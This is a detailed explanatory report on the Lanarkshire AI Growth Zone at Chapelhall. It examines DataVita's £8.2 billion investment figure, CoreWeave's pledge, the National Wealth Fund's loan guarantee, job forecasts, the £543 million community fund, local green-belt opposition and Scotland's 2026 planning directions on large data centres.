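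| Part of the plan | Assumed cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 476 MW of new data centres | £7.1 million per MW | £3.4 billion |
| 800 MW of wind | £1.5 million per MW | £1.2 billion |
| 400 MW of solar | £0.6 million per MW | £0.2 billion |
| 2,400 MWh of batteries | £0.2 million per MWh | £0.5 billion |
| CoreWeave's computers | As announced | Up to £1.5 billion |
| Total | | About £6.8 billion |

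The other £1.4 billion could pay for the grid connection, the private wires and the innovation parks. On this estimate, £8.2 billion is a believable price for the plan only if it excludes most of the computers. GPUs and the equipment around them cost roughly £20 million or more per megawatt, so filling the whole campus with about 435 MW of computers would cost at least £8.7 billion, more than the entire announced investment. Including them would bring the table's total to about £14 billion. DataVita may have left them out because its tenants would buy them.

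The figure could also include running costs. Hugh Milward of Microsoft told a UK Parliament committee that his company looks at its investment in terms of "both opex and capex", meaning running costs as well as buildings and equipment. At the Scottish Greens' estimate of £900 million a year, electricity alone for a full 500 MW site would cost £8.2 billion over about nine years. Nothing suggests that DataVita included electricity, but it has not explained what the figure covers.

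### CoreWeave's £1.5 billion

CoreWeave's £1.5 billion is the largest sum with a named investor. In the January announcement, Ben Richardson, who runs CoreWeave's international business, called it an investment "with DataVita".

The £1.5 billion sounded less specific to Scotland when CoreWeave first announced it. Capacity's *CoreWeave pledges £1.5bn to power sustainable UK AI innovation* (2025) described it as funding for capacity and operations across the UK. Oladimeji (2025), in *CoreWeave Plans £1.5bn UK AI Data Center Investment*, wrote that it "includes a deployment" at a DataVita data centre. Lanarkshire's share could therefore be all or only part of the money.

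The DV1 expansion and DV3 should have room for about 35 to 50 MW of computers. At £20 million to £25 million per megawatt, the computers would cost between £0.7 billion and £1.25 billion. This rough estimate suggests that most of the £1.5 billion could go to Chapelhall, with some left for other sites or later equipment.

The £1.5 billion brought CoreWeave's total pledges to the UK to £2.5 billion. CoreWeave had committed the first £1 billion in May 2024 to set up and expand its British operations. There is dispute over how it spent that first £1 billion. The Scottish think tank Common Weal, summarising an investigation by The Guardian, wrote that CoreWeave had only become a customer of existing data centres in London's Docklands and near Gatwick. It found no sign that CoreWeave had invested in anything there except computer chips.

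Common Weal is hostile to the industry, and CoreWeave normally puts its computers in other companies' buildings. The arrangement at Chapelhall is similar, except that DataVita is constructing a new building as well as expanding an old one.

### Why imported chips add less to the local economy

Nvidia designs its GPUs in the United States and has most of them made in Taiwan. When CoreWeave buys them for a British data centre, most of the money leaves the country. Statisticians calculating gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output, add the purchase as investment and subtract it as an import, so the two cancel out.

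If £1.35 billion of CoreWeave's £1.5 billion paid for imported computers and the other £150 million paid for installation and other work in Britain, the spending would add £150 million to British GDP, a tenth of the headline figure. Lanarkshire's share would be smaller, because some of the specialist installers would come from elsewhere.

The chips bring in income once they are running. CoreWeave pays rent to DataVita, the equipment needs maintenance, and the computing that CoreWeave sells from Chapelhall counts towards British output. But much of that revenue has to cover the cost of the chips, and the profit belongs to an American company. CoreWeave will also eventually have to import replacement GPUs.

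A pound of DataVita's construction budget is worth more to Lanarkshire than a pound of CoreWeave's chip budget, although both count equally towards the £8.2 billion. Groundworks, concrete and most construction labour are hard to import, but a good deal of the construction money goes on transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment that may come from abroad.

### Who has checked the number

The government did not mention any check of its own on DataVita's figure. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026) reports that the Guardian's investigations suggested the growth zone programme relied on unaudited financial figures. An auditor could test a forecast's assumptions and look for signed contracts, but could not confirm the forecast as it would last year's accounts.

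The government seems to have done little to check the figures, judging by those for other zones. CMS cited a Guardian report that £20 billion of a "potential" £30 billion for a site in North Tyneside was "totally hypothetical". In Northumberland, as in Lanarkshire, ministers repeated somebody else's figure. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked where the government had got its figure of 4,000 jobs for a data centre there, it named the county council, according to Foxglove.

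The Scottish Government's due diligence was meant to support the bid, so the lenders' checks before the August loans were probably the most demanding. Lenders normally examine the construction costs, the tenant's contract and the borrower's accounts before they risk their own money. Those checks would have covered DV1 and DV3, but the lenders would have learned little from them about the other £7.9 billion.

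### The August 2026 loans

On 18 August 2026 DataVita announced loans from five lenders to expand DV1 and build DV3. ING, ABN AMRO and Santander are lending £252.5 million between them. The Scottish National Investment Bank, which the Scottish Government owns, is lending £35 million. Subtracting these loans from the approximate total of £300 million leaves about £12.5 million for Siemens Financial Services.

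ING advised on the deal and coordinated the lenders. Santander is the agent, the bank that normally collects the borrower's payments and passes them on to the other lenders. It had previously lent DataVita £4.6 million.

The National Wealth Fund has guaranteed 80% of the three commercial banks' lending at Chapelhall, or £202 million, but isn't lending any money itself. The Scottish National Investment Bank and Siemens have no such guarantee. The Institute for Government's *National Wealth Fund* describes the fund's purpose as drawing private money into infrastructure and other priority areas. The deal was the fund's first support for computing capacity in the UK.

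The fund pays the £202 million only if DataVita fails to repay the loans. The money is not a grant, as *Dell joins Lanarkshire AI park* (Salvador, 2026) pointed out, and DataVita doesn't receive it on top of the loans. DataVita should be able to repay the loans from CoreWeave's rent under its 15-year lease.

### Who would lose money if DataVita defaulted

The detailed terms of the guarantee are not public. The fund's standard terms show roughly what would happen, and a law firm that helped to write them explained them in Hogan Lovells' *UK Infrastructure Bank's Guarantee to support UK infrastructure projects* (2023). The UK Infrastructure Bank was the National Wealth Fund's name until October 2024. On those terms:

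1. DataVita misses a scheduled payment, and the banks claim the guaranteed part from the fund.
2. The fund pays within five business days. If it fails to, the banks can claim directly from the Treasury, which must pay within two more.
3. DataVita immediately owes the fund whatever the fund has paid.
4. The fund takes over the banks' rights for that amount, including their claim on the project's assets.

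The guarantee follows the original repayment schedule even if a default makes the whole loan due at once, so the fund would pay in instalments, possibly over many years. Any final loss would fall on taxpayers, because HM Treasury (2026) has agreed to make sure that the fund can meet its payments.

Suppose DataVita borrows the full £300 million and defaults before repaying any of it. The lenders sell the buildings and recover £180 million after costs, or 60% of the debt. Suppose also that all the lenders rank equally, so each recovers 60% of what it is owed, and that the fund shares in the proceeds for the part of the debt it has covered. For simplicity, this example leaves out interest and the timing of payments.

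The three banks are owed £252.5 million. The fund pays them £202 million, which leaves them £50.5 million short. The sale recovers £151.5 million of the debt owed to them, of which the fund takes 80% (£121.2 million) and the banks take 20% (£30.3 million). The fund loses £80.8 million and the banks lose £20.2 million.

| | Amount at risk | Loss if lenders recover 90% | Loss at 60% | Loss at 30% |
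|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Wealth Fund | £202 million | £20 million | £81 million | £141 million |
| ING, ABN AMRO and Santander | £50.5 million | £5 million | £20 million | £35 million |
| Scottish National Investment Bank | £35 million | £4 million | £14 million | £25 million |
| Siemens Financial Services | About £12.5 million | £1 million | £5 million | £9 million |
| Total | About £300 million | £30 million | £120 million | £210 million |

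The two public bodies would bear 79% of the loss in each case. Private lenders have only about £63 million of their own money at risk, which is less than 1% of the £8.2 billion.

If the banks ranked ahead of the fund for their uncovered £50.5 million, they would lose nothing in the 60% case and the fund would lose £101 million. Equal ranking seems more likely, because Hogan Lovells expected the fund to insist on the same security as the lenders it guarantees.

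DataVita and its parent would lose their own investment before any lender lost money. The amount they have invested is not public. If the loans cover 70% of the cost, the two projects cost about £430 million, and a sale for £180 million would be a loss of nearly 60% of their value. Such a severe fall is plausible if a slump in demand for AI computing caused the default.

### Why the banks wanted a guarantee

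Oliver Holbourn, the fund's chief executive, said in the UK government's August announcement that private finance "can be difficult to secure for emerging infrastructure at this scale". DataVita is a fairly small company borrowing a large amount to build for one tenant, and banks have little experience of how well an AI data centre keeps its value over 15 years.

The guarantee also makes the loan cheaper for the banks to hold. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their own capital, and a larger part for riskier loans. Hogan Lovells explained that the Treasury's backing is designed to let banks treat the guaranteed part as if they had lent it to the UK government. If a bank needed £10 of capital for every £100 it lent to DataVita and none for government-backed lending, the three banks would need about £25 million of capital without the guarantee and £5 million with it.

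Companies also commonly use guarantees to get longer loans. According to a press release in Treasury Today, a similar guarantee gave SSEN Transmission, which runs the high-voltage grid in the north of Scotland, access to longer-term bank loans that better matched the life of its equipment. The fund may have done the same for DataVita, but the length of DataVita's loans is not public.

Murray reports in *National Wealth Fund confirms £800m guarantee for Scottish green grid upgrade* that the fund also covered 80% of the lending in that case, or £800 million of a £1 billion loan. The borrower was a regulated grid company with millions of captive customers. The fund covered up to 70% of a £500 million lending programme for universities, on which Slaughter and May advised. So 80% is a normal level of cover, and we can infer little from it about how risky the fund thought DataVita was.

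It is harder to tell whether DataVita needed the guarantee. The government credited the guarantee with helping to "unlock" the whole package, but construction was already well under way, so DataVita evidently had enough money to start. It may have been spending its own funds while expecting the loans, or the banks may have been willing to lend without the guarantee on worse terms. The two lenders that the guarantee did not cover are weak evidence that the project could have been financed without it, because one is a public bank with a mission to support Scotland's economy and the other lent a small amount.

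### What the public gets in return

DataVita is presumably paying the fund a regular fee, since that is how the guarantees normally work. The National Wealth Fund's *Our products and terms* says pricing will be "on a commercial basis to reflect the risks". The fund can offer easier terms, most often when a government department covers the cost, but nobody has suggested that it did so here. Salvador noted that the announcement did not mention the fee.

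At a hypothetical fee of 2% a year, the fund would earn about £4 million annually on £202 million. If a default would cost it £81 million, as in the 60% case, that fee would cover the expected loss from a 5% chance of default each year. A 1% fee would cover a 2.5% chance. The difference matters because of CoreWeave's finances, and an outsider cannot judge whether taxpayers got a fair price without knowing the actual fee.

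The National Wealth Fund's *Financing the future* says the fund also aims to earn a return for the taxpayer. The most it can earn from a guarantee is the fee. The announcements mention no public shareholding, so if the campus becomes very valuable, the gain would go to DataVita's owners. The Scottish National Investment Bank will earn interest on its £35 million loan, at a rate it has not published. Because its loan is not guaranteed, it should be charging more than a lender whose loan is.

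The government would argue that the public also gets the data centres, their jobs and the first payments towards the community fund. Those benefits would justify the guarantee only to the extent that DataVita could not have expanded DV1 and built DV3 without it.

### The money still to find

| Part of the £8.2 billion | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans for DV1 and DV3 | About £300 million | Agreed |
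| CoreWeave's investment | Up to £1.5 billion | Pledged; Lanarkshire's share unclear |
| DV4 | £850 million | Awaiting planning permission; no lender announced |
| Everything else | About £5.6 billion or more | No named investor |

This assumes that the £8.2 billion includes CoreWeave's money, which seems likely but neither company has confirmed. The last row also includes whatever DataVita and HFD have themselves spent on DV1 and DV3. DataVita appears to have announced no further loans or investors between August and early December.

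DV4 will be the next test of DataVita's ability to borrow. Loans for 70% of its cost would total about £595 million, nearly twice the August package, and lenders will probably want planning permission and a signed tenant first.

DataVita could not easily finance the whole campus in the same way. If loans covered 70% of the £8.2 billion and the National Wealth Fund guaranteed two-thirds of that borrowing, its guarantees would total about £3.8 billion. For comparison, the UK Infrastructure Bank could initially guarantee up to £10 billion across the whole country. Later buildings will probably need private lenders who accept more of the risk. Lenders may be more willing to do that once DV3 is open and CoreWeave has paid its rent for a year or two.

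## Jobs, the community fund and the people who live nearby

Of the 3,400 jobs forecast for the zone, about 2,600 are in construction and will end when the building work does. The UK government called the other 800 or so "the high-paying AI jobs of the future". They include AI researchers and coders as well as the permanent staff who will run and maintain the data centres, but the government did not give a number for each group. The 3,400 jobs also include 50 apprenticeships.

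North Lanarkshire Council described the 3,400 jobs as "direct" and expected "potentially up to 7,000 jobs in the wider area". It is unclear from this wording whether the 7,000 includes the 3,400.

### How forecasters count jobs

The Scottish Government's *Substantiated facts of employment statement made by a Member of Parliament*, a reply about renewable energy, sets out the three usual categories of jobs. Direct jobs are at the companies themselves, indirect jobs are at their suppliers, and induced jobs exist because workers in the first two groups spend their wages. A technician in DV3 at Chapelhall would have a direct job, a worker at the factory that made its cables would have an indirect one, and an extra waiter at a café in Airdrie would have an induced one.

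Forecasters usually estimate the direct jobs and then apply a multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, every 100 direct jobs support another 50 elsewhere. The council's figures imply a multiplier of about 2 if the 7,000 includes the direct jobs, and about 3 if it doesn't. DSIT used 1.5 to 1.6 for the South Wales zone. With those multipliers, Lanarkshire's 3,400 direct jobs would become about 5,100 to 5,400 in total.

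These job forecasts are normally gross totals. If an electrician leaves a job in Motherwell to work at Chapelhall and nobody fills the old post, the total includes the Chapelhall job even though Lanarkshire has no more jobs than before.

Construction work is easier to compare in job-years, where one job-year is one person working for a year. Scottish Construction Now reported that DV4 would support 2,650 construction job-years over two years, an average of 1,325 people at a time. At the same rate per megawatt, building 476 MW of new data centres would take about 10,500 job-years, enough to employ around 2,600 people for four years or 1,050 for ten. The government's construction figure is therefore believable if DataVita builds the campus very quickly.

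Only some of the construction jobs that the government called "immediate" are immediate. The Scottish National Investment Bank expects about 600 construction jobs from the DV1 expansion and DV3, so the other roughly 2,000 depend on projects that don't yet have permission or finance.

It is also unclear how many of the workers will be local. Samson (2026), in *Will Scotland benefit from the AI data centre boom?*, pointed out that nobody can guarantee construction jobs for local people. DataVita expects local suppliers to deliver at least 40% of DV4's capital contracts, or about £340 million of work. That could help Lanarkshire a good deal, depending on how far away a "local" supplier can be and how much of the equipment these suppliers import.

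### Where the 3,400 came from

The figure is officially credited to DataVita, but EuropeanPowell reports that DSIT scaled it down from the North East zone's figure. Both could be true if DataVita and DSIT worked on it together. APRS confirms that it received a reply from the government about the Lanarkshire estimates.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) did use this kind of method for South Wales, as it explained in *Our response to your freedom of information request* (2025). It took the 1,200 construction jobs and 400 operational jobs it expected at Cambois, a data centre development in Northumberland, scaled them up for the larger capacity in South Wales, and applied its multiplier. Cambois alone would come to about 2,400 to 2,560 jobs using this method, so DSIT must have roughly doubled the figures to reach its South Wales forecast of more than 5,000.

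Northumberland County Council gave ministers the total of 4,000 jobs for Cambois. The council told Foxglove that the figure came from QTS, the company that wanted to build the data centres there. The government therefore used a developer's forecast for Cambois as its own forecast for another site.

If the Lanarkshire figure has the same origin, it might already include indirect and induced jobs. The council would then have counted some jobs twice when it treated all 3,400 as direct and added a wider total. The ratio of construction to operational jobs is weak evidence that the figures are related, since it is 3 at Cambois and 3.25 in Lanarkshire. The ratio is much higher for DataVita's own buildings, at about 6 for the DV1 expansion and DV3 and 11 for DV4.

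Glasgow City Region, a partnership of local councils, has since written that the plan "will bring" 800 AI jobs and 2,600 construction jobs.

### Is 800 a plausible number?

A typical UK data centre of 5.7 to 7 MW has the equivalent of 20 to 88 full-time operational staff, according to a 2024 report by techUK, the technology industry's trade body. DSIT cited the report in its letter. These are the best figures for data centres already operating, and the other figures in the table are forecasts.

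| Site | Capacity | Permanent jobs | Jobs per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical UK data centre | 5.7–7 MW | 20–88 | About 3–15 |
| DV1 expansion and DV3 | About 40–60 MW | About 100 | About 1.7–2.5 |
| DV4 | About 120 MW | 120 | 1.0 |
| M40 Campus, England | About 300 MW | About 400 | 1.3 |
| Whole Lanarkshire zone | 500 MW | About 800, including AI researchers | 1.6 |

The M40 forecast comes from the *Request Document SDC M40 Campus Section 35 Direction*, in which the project's developer asks the government to treat it as nationally significant.

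Large data centres need fewer people per megawatt because many jobs don't grow in number with the electricity supply. A site needs gate guards and night-shift engineers whether it uses 10 MW or 100. DSIT ignored this when it used techUK's figures for small sites to argue that hundreds of megawatts in South Wales would probably create "thousands" of jobs, though it was counting jobs at suppliers and in construction too. DSIT also compared its forecast with an American business lobby's figure of 157 jobs at a "typical" data centre. The link to the lobby's report contains a ChatGPT tag, so an official may have found the report through ChatGPT.

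DataVita's own forecasts are a better guide. The DV1 expansion, DV3 and DV4 would have about 220 permanent jobs between them. If the rest of the campus had one job per megawatt, as at DV4, it would add about 300, for a total of 520. The remaining 280 of the 800 would have to be researchers, coders and other staff, most likely at the innovation parks. That is possible, but it depends on companies choosing to move to Chapelhall, and some may only move from elsewhere in Scotland.

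The M40 developer expected an annual wage bill of £17 million to £27 million for its 400 jobs, or £42,500 to £67,500 per job. At those rates, the 220 jobs in DataVita's next three projects would pay about £9 million to £15 million a year. These wages would be useful to a former mining and steel district, but they are small relative to more than £1 billion of construction.

### The criticism and the government's reply

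APRS published a report on data centre jobs in March 2026, covered in STV News' *Ministers accused of using ‘hugely inflated’ jobs figures for data centres*. APRS director Kat Jones said that data centres usually employ between 20 and 50 people. The charity has also argued that up to 90% of the Lanarkshire jobs are temporary or "ghost jobs" that might not be in Scotland, according to Scottish Business News. At 90%, about 340 lasting jobs would remain in Lanarkshire. Construction accounts for only 76% of the total, so APRS must also doubt more than half of the 800 non-construction jobs.

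The charity's range of 20 to 50 looks low for buildings of this size, since DataVita expects 120 people at DV4. But DataVita has an interest in a high forecast while it seeks planning permission, and nobody can check the figure until the building opens.

APRS also broke down the 4,000 jobs forecast for Cambois in Northumberland into 1,200 in construction, 2,700 indirect or induced, and only 100 at the data centre. DSIT put the operational jobs there at 400. If APRS is right, any forecast that DSIT scaled from Cambois starts with four times as many permanent jobs as it should. Jones suggested that officials assume each job creates up to six more. That doesn't match DSIT's method for South Wales, where each direct job supports only about half of another, or the Northumberland total, which assumes about two more jobs for each direct one.

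APRS also looked at northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. It found that data centres there created three jobs for every $100 million invested over the past decade, compared with 168 in manufacturing. At those rates, investing £8.2 billion (about $10.9 billion) would create around 330 jobs in data centres or about 18,000 in manufacturing.

The Virginia rate implies only about 2,100 jobs from $71 billion of investment, which seems low for so many data centres and may leave out contractors. Also, no one is offering Lanarkshire £8.2 billion of factories as an alternative. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to judge the number of jobs by the size of an investment.

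A UK government spokesperson replied that APRS had misrepresented how officials count jobs on major projects. The spokesperson said the government had "never claimed that thousands of people will work inside a data centre" and that its figures included construction, suppliers and the wider economy. The spokesperson also said that AI data centres, like energy networks and transport, allow other businesses to grow, and warned that without them Britain would send the jobs abroad and buy back the computing.

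The first part of the reply is fair for Lanarkshire, because the January press release did separate the 800 jobs from construction jobs. But the release's summary described all 3,400 as high-value jobs, which would have misled anyone who read only that. The comparison with energy networks is a reasonable case for building data centres somewhere in Britain, but a weaker case for building them in Chapelhall, since the computers' users can be anywhere.

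Construction workers were on site by early December 2026, but neither DataVita nor the government appears to have published a count of new permanent staff or apprentices by then.

### The £543 million fund

DataVita has promised to raise £543 million for the community fund as its data centres open. Over 15 years, that averages £36.2 million a year, or £72,400 for each of the 500 MW. North Lanarkshire has about 340,000 residents, so the average would be a little over £100 per person a year if the fund covered the whole council area. The amount per person would be far higher if the fund covered only Chapelhall and its neighbours.

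That average assumes all 500 MW run for the full 15 years. If only the DV1 expansion and DV3 open, their 40 to 60 MW would raise about £2.9 million to £4.3 million a year, or £43 million to £65 million over the 15 years.

DataVita's published figure for DV4 implies a lower rate. Scottish Construction Now reports that the company will put £75 million into a DV4 Community Investment Fund over 15 years. That is £5 million a year, or about £41,700 per megawatt a year if the building's capacity is 120 MW. APRS lists DV4 at 100 to 125 MW, which gives £40,000 to £50,000. The fund is presumably DV4's share of the £543 million, though DataVita has not explained how the two relate.

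| Capacity | Total at £72,400 per MW a year | Total at DV4's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW for 15 years (DV1 expansion and DV3) | £54 million | £31 million |
| 170 MW for 15 years (with DV4) | £185 million | £106 million |
| 500 MW for 15 years | £543 million | £313 million |
| 500 MW built in stages, payments to 2040 | £290 million | £167 million |

The last row uses an invented timetable, with 50 MW open from 2027, 170 MW from 2030 and 500 MW from 2035. Timing matters because the government promised the money "over the next 15 years", and most of the campus will not exist for several of those years. To reach £543 million by 2040 on that timetable, DataVita would have to pay about £136,000 per megawatt a year, more than three times DV4's rate. If it instead pays for 15 years from each building's opening, delays would postpone the payments without reducing the total, but at DV4's rate that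 total would still be only £313 million.

Even the lower rate is generous by local standards, since Scottish wind farms have usually paid communities about £5,000 per megawatt a year. DataVita can more easily afford to pay above that, because a megawatt of data centre capacity earns much more than a megawatt of wind. The planned electricity discount could also save the campus up to £80 million a year at full size, more than twice the fund's average annual payment.

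HFD Group has separately promised £1 million a year to local charities and community groups, which would total £15 million over 15 years. The government's announcement did not tie the money to data centre capacity, so payments could start before any new building opens. If only the DV1 expansion and DV3 opened, and paid at DV4's rate, HFD's money would be about a third of all community payments.

The government's £5 million for AI adoption is separate from both.

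DataVita also expects DV4 to generate more than £30 million in business rates over 25 years, or £1.2 million a year. The council will collect this money, but the Scottish Government pools business rates and shares them among councils, so North Lanarkshire's budget will not necessarily rise by the same amount.

### Who will control the money

DataVita has promised that an independent board will govern the DV4 fund and invest in projects that local communities propose and lead. It does not appear to have said who will appoint the board, which villages can apply or whether the same board will run the rest of the £543 million. Ministers have already listed some uses for the larger fund, including training, after-school coding clubs and support for foodbanks, but an independent board might choose differently.

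No binding agreement to pay the money is public. DataVita could sign a contract with the council or a community trust, which could then sue over missed payments. The contract could also require any future owner of the campus to keep paying. Terms may exist in the zone application, which the Scottish Government has withheld, or among the milestones DataVita must meet to keep its status. For now, residents are relying on the company's word, although breaking a written promise in a planning application would be embarrassing.

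In August the UK government wrote that people in Lanarkshire were "already" feeling the benefits, but in the same sentence it described the fund as "in the works". No public record shows a payment from the fund by early December. HFD does not appear to have published a list of payments from its £1 million a year either.

### Land, noise and consultation

Much of the local opposition concerns the loss of green belt land. Diane Davidson is secretary of the Woodhall Faskine and Palacecraig Conservation Group, which has campaigned for ten years to protect the green belt. In STV News' *Campaigners reveal concerns over data centre ‘greengrab’ of land*, she said farmers and other landowners were under "immense pressure" to sell to developers. She expected the area to lose productive farmland and wildlife corridors while the profits went to global technology companies.

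Landowners who sell or lease their land will presumably profit from the project. Their neighbours and any tenant farmers could lose the use or enjoyment of the same fields and get nothing directly, which is one reason it matters who controls the community fund.

Jones said contractors had already felled ancient oaks on green belt land to extend the existing data centre site. DataVita plans to plant about 1,000 metres of native hedgerow at DV4, at least twice the length it will remove. New hedges can replace old ones within a decade or two, but they cannot replace ancient trees.

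Samson reported that neighbours have also complained about construction noise. DV4 alone would take two years to build, and the remaining 300 MW or so would need several more large projects. People living near York Road could therefore have building work close by well into the 2030s, even if the finished data centres are quiet. The effect on house prices is unknown, since there seems to be no published study of sales around Chapelhall.

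DataVita has consulted residents about DV4 more than the law requires. It held four public events instead of the required two, put the exhibition material online and updated its answers to common questions after each event. Residents' comments led to a lower building and a study of the greenhouse, but this came after ministers had chosen the site. Residents had no comparable chance to discuss whether Chapelhall should host a 500 MW campus.

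Companies had better access to ministers. EuropeanPowell, drawing on Spotlight on Corruption's research, reported that businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations in ministerial meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. That figure covers the whole UK.

Davidson also objected that separate applications for each part of the project were "disguising the true size of the picture". APRS has written to the council and both governments asking them to coordinate their decisions and publish everything linked to the zone. The council replied that it supports the zone in principle but will assess each application on its merits. That is the normal legal position, but it doesn't really answer Davidson's objection that there is no single decision on the whole campus.

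### The case for hosting it

Jim Logue, the council's leader, sees the zone as part of North Lanarkshire's recovery from the loss of heavy industry. He argued that the area powered the industrial revolution and is "the natural home to lead the next one". The council pointed to its 340 km full-fibre network, a large road-building programme and its work with schools and colleges on digital skills. Richard Lochhead, speaking for the Scottish Government in STV News' *Lanarkshire will be one of the most advanced AI sites*, said the zone would support high-quality jobs and create opportunities for businesses and researchers.

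Danny Quinn of DataVita wants Scotland to become "an exporter of intelligence". He compared electricity to barley and computing to whisky, which earns Scotland far more than exporting the barley would. The comparison is a good argument for using surplus wind power in Scotland rather than wasting it. But Scotch whisky has to be made in Scotland, which gives distillers there a lasting advantage, while CoreWeave can sell the same computing from many other countries.

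The strongest local argument for the project is probably that North Lanarkshire needs investment and has few other offers this large. Even 220 well-paid permanent jobs and £5 million a year for community projects would be worth having. But the location is open to question. The council reported that North Lanarkshire has around 58% of the land set aside for employment in the Glasgow City Region, yet the two largest data centre sites are mainly on green belt.

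## Planning permission and Scotland's debate on large data centres

The UK government awards AI Growth Zone status, but the status does not give DataVita planning permission. In Scotland, the local council decides planning applications unless Scottish ministers take them over. DataVita had permission for the DV1 expansion and DV3 before the site became a growth zone. In the summer of 2026, when Scottish politicians began to argue about how many large data centres the country should have, it had no permission for DV4 or the later buildings. On 8 December, the Scottish Government announced that ministers would take over all the live applications.

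### From first notice to decision

The developer of a large project must notify the council at least 12 weeks before applying for planning permission, and consult the public in the meantime. DataVita lodged notices for two large sites on 19 January, so it could have applied from mid-April. Such notices lapse after 18 months, so DataVita will have to start the consultation again if it has not applied for those sites by July 2027.

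The council judges an application against its local development plan and National Planning Framework 4 (NPF4), which the Scottish Government adopted in 2023. By law it must follow them unless other planning considerations justify a different decision. Growth zone status could be one of those considerations, but so could noise, traffic or the loss of countryside.

Green belt policy is probably the most difficult part of NPF4 for the two large sites. The policy allows renewable energy projects in the green belt in principle, but is less clear on data centres. It also allows "essential infrastructure", which includes digital communications, and DataVita could argue that a data centre qualifies. An objector could reply that a data centre renting out GPUs is more like a factory than a phone network. DataVita would also have to explain why the building could not go elsewhere, which is difficult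 in a district with so much spare employment land.

CMS's *Data Centre Consenting in Scotland* says councils increasingly ask developers to sign a legal agreement as well. These "section 75" agreements can make a developer pay for things like road improvements, and they normally bind later owners of the land. The payments have to deal with the effects of the development, so the agreements usually don't cover a general community fund. Permission for DV4 would therefore probably not make its promised £75 million fund enforceable.

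A developer can appeal to the Scottish ministers if the council refuses permission, or if it fails to decide a large application within four months and no extension has been agreed. An independent official called a reporter decides most appeals. Ministers can "recall" an appeal and decide it themselves, or "call in" an application before the council has decided. In both cases, a reporter normally examines the evidence before ministers decide. Anyone unhappy with the ministers' decision can challenge it in court only on legal grounds.

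Applications for wind and solar farms above 50 MW go straight to the Scottish ministers, who consult the council. Under an agreement with the wind industry, the government aims to decide within one year, or two if there is a public inquiry. If DataVita applied in spring 2027 and needed three years to build after approval, its large wind farms would start operating in 2031 or 2032.

### What makes a data centre "green"

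NPF4 lists green data centres among its "national developments", projects whose need the Scottish Government has already accepted. CMS wrote that councils must identify and support them. A developer whose project qualifies does not have to prove that Scotland needs it, but the council still has to assess the site and the project's effects.

NPF4 does not clearly define a green data centre. The term appears only in the entry on the fibre broadband network. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland, a coalition of more than 70 organisations, argued in a letter to ministers on 29 September (*New developments regarding hyperscale data centres*, 2026) that the term should cover only small data centres that support broadband. On that reading, the policy would not support a 500 MW AI campus.

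The coalition is probably right about what the policy's writers intended. The Scottish Greens' *Stop hyper-scale data centres in Scotland* (2026) pointed out that the government did the work for its last planning update in 2022, before ChatGPT launched. But the entry does not appear to set a maximum size, so developers can reasonably claim that it covers their projects too.

The choice of energy test matters even more. Almost any data centre could pass a test that accepted certificates matched to its electricity use over a whole year. If the test required hourly matching with new wind or solar farms, DV4 and most of its competitors would fail without a private wire and a great deal of storage.

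Companies have an interest in how a "green" data centre is defined. In *What makes a data centre 'green'?*, Dobson (2026) reported for the investigative site The Ferret that one major developer had lobbied for its own definition. Critics told The Ferret that companies must not "write the rules".

### Twenty-four projects and 6,000 MW

Scotland's data centres have used very little power until now. In June 2024 the country had 11 data centres, which used 10 MW in total, according to Stop Climate Chaos Scotland's *Hyperscale AI data centres briefing and recommendations* (2026). That figure must be actual use rather than capacity, since DV1 alone can draw 24 MW.

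In February 2026, Scotland Against Spin's *on the theme of data centres* (2026) cited a count by APRS of 17 hyperscale projects in the planning system, needing between 4,450 and 4,950 MW. By July the Scottish Greens were counting 24 projects, at various stages, that would use up to 6,000 MW. They calculated that this was more than one and a half times Scotland's peak demand of about 4,000 MW, a comparison that has dominated the debate since. Existing demand would come on top, so the total could reach two and a half times today's peak.

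Other counts differ. On 8 December, the Scottish Greens wrote in *SNP must must put people before profit in hyperscale data centre guidance* (2026) that the first 24 applications could use about 8,000 MW, twice the winter peak, but they did not explain the increase. The same day, BriefTea's *Scotland to limit large data centres to green projects only*, a summary of a BBC News report, put the number of proposed projects at 18 or more.

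All the power figures are upper limits. They assume that every developer gets permission, money and a grid connection, builds to full size, and runs at full power when everyone else's demand is highest, which won't happen. But even a third of the 6,000 MW would add demand equal to half of Scotland's current peak, and the Lanarkshire campus alone would add an eighth.

Stop Climate Chaos Scotland (2026) made a better argument for national planning in a letter to John Swinney on 5 March. It pointed out that the government's draft Climate Change Plan left out the demand from data centres already in the planning system. That omission is a problem even if only a few of them go ahead.

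### Motions, votes and directions

Press reports in 2026 often did not distinguish between motions passed by a political party, votes in the Scottish Parliament and legal directions from ministers, even though only the directions bound councils.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal effect on councils |
|---|---|---|
| By 3 August | The Scottish National Party (SNP) passed a motion | None |
| 17 August | Ministers issued a direction on notification | Must tell ministers about applications above 50 MW |
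| 16 September | Parliament voted for a pause in decisions | None |
| 17 September | A second direction took effect | Must have an environmental impact assessment above 50 MW |
| 8 December | Ministers announced a national framework and the call-in of live applications | Lose the decision on each application that ministers call in |

In December 2025, APRS and the Environmental Rights Centre for Scotland asked the government for a pause. Morning Star's *Scottish Greens call for a halt to data centre ‘land grab’* reported that by early July 2026 Edinburgh and East Ayrshire councils also wanted one, and Swinney had told Parliament that new guidance was under "active consideration".

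The SNP's motion was more awkward for Swinney because the SNP is his own party and runs the Scottish Government. The motion's supporters warned of "overdevelopment", and it repeated the claim about one and a half times peak demand. It was a party motion that ministers could ignore, but CMS's *Scotland’s AI data centre ambitions face potential pause* (2026) described it as passed "in the Scottish Government", which makes it sound like official policy.

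On 17 August ministers took their first legal step, issuing a direction that requires councils to send them any application for a data centre above 50 MW within seven days of validating it, meaning accepting it as complete. The direction, published in the Scottish Government's *Planning* (2026), also covers applications that councils were already considering. The industry body techUK stressed in *Scotland's new data centre planning direction* that the change "does not amount to a moratorium" and that councils could still make the decisions.

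Ministers intervened in three cases that day, a month before the parliamentary debate. They recalled an appeal over an Edinburgh data centre, recorded in DPEA's *PPA-230-2794 (Planning Permission Appeal)* (2026), after the city council had refused permission in principle. This showed that they were willing to take a decision away from a council. They also required environmental impact assessments for another Edinburgh campus and for one at Auchtertool in Fife.

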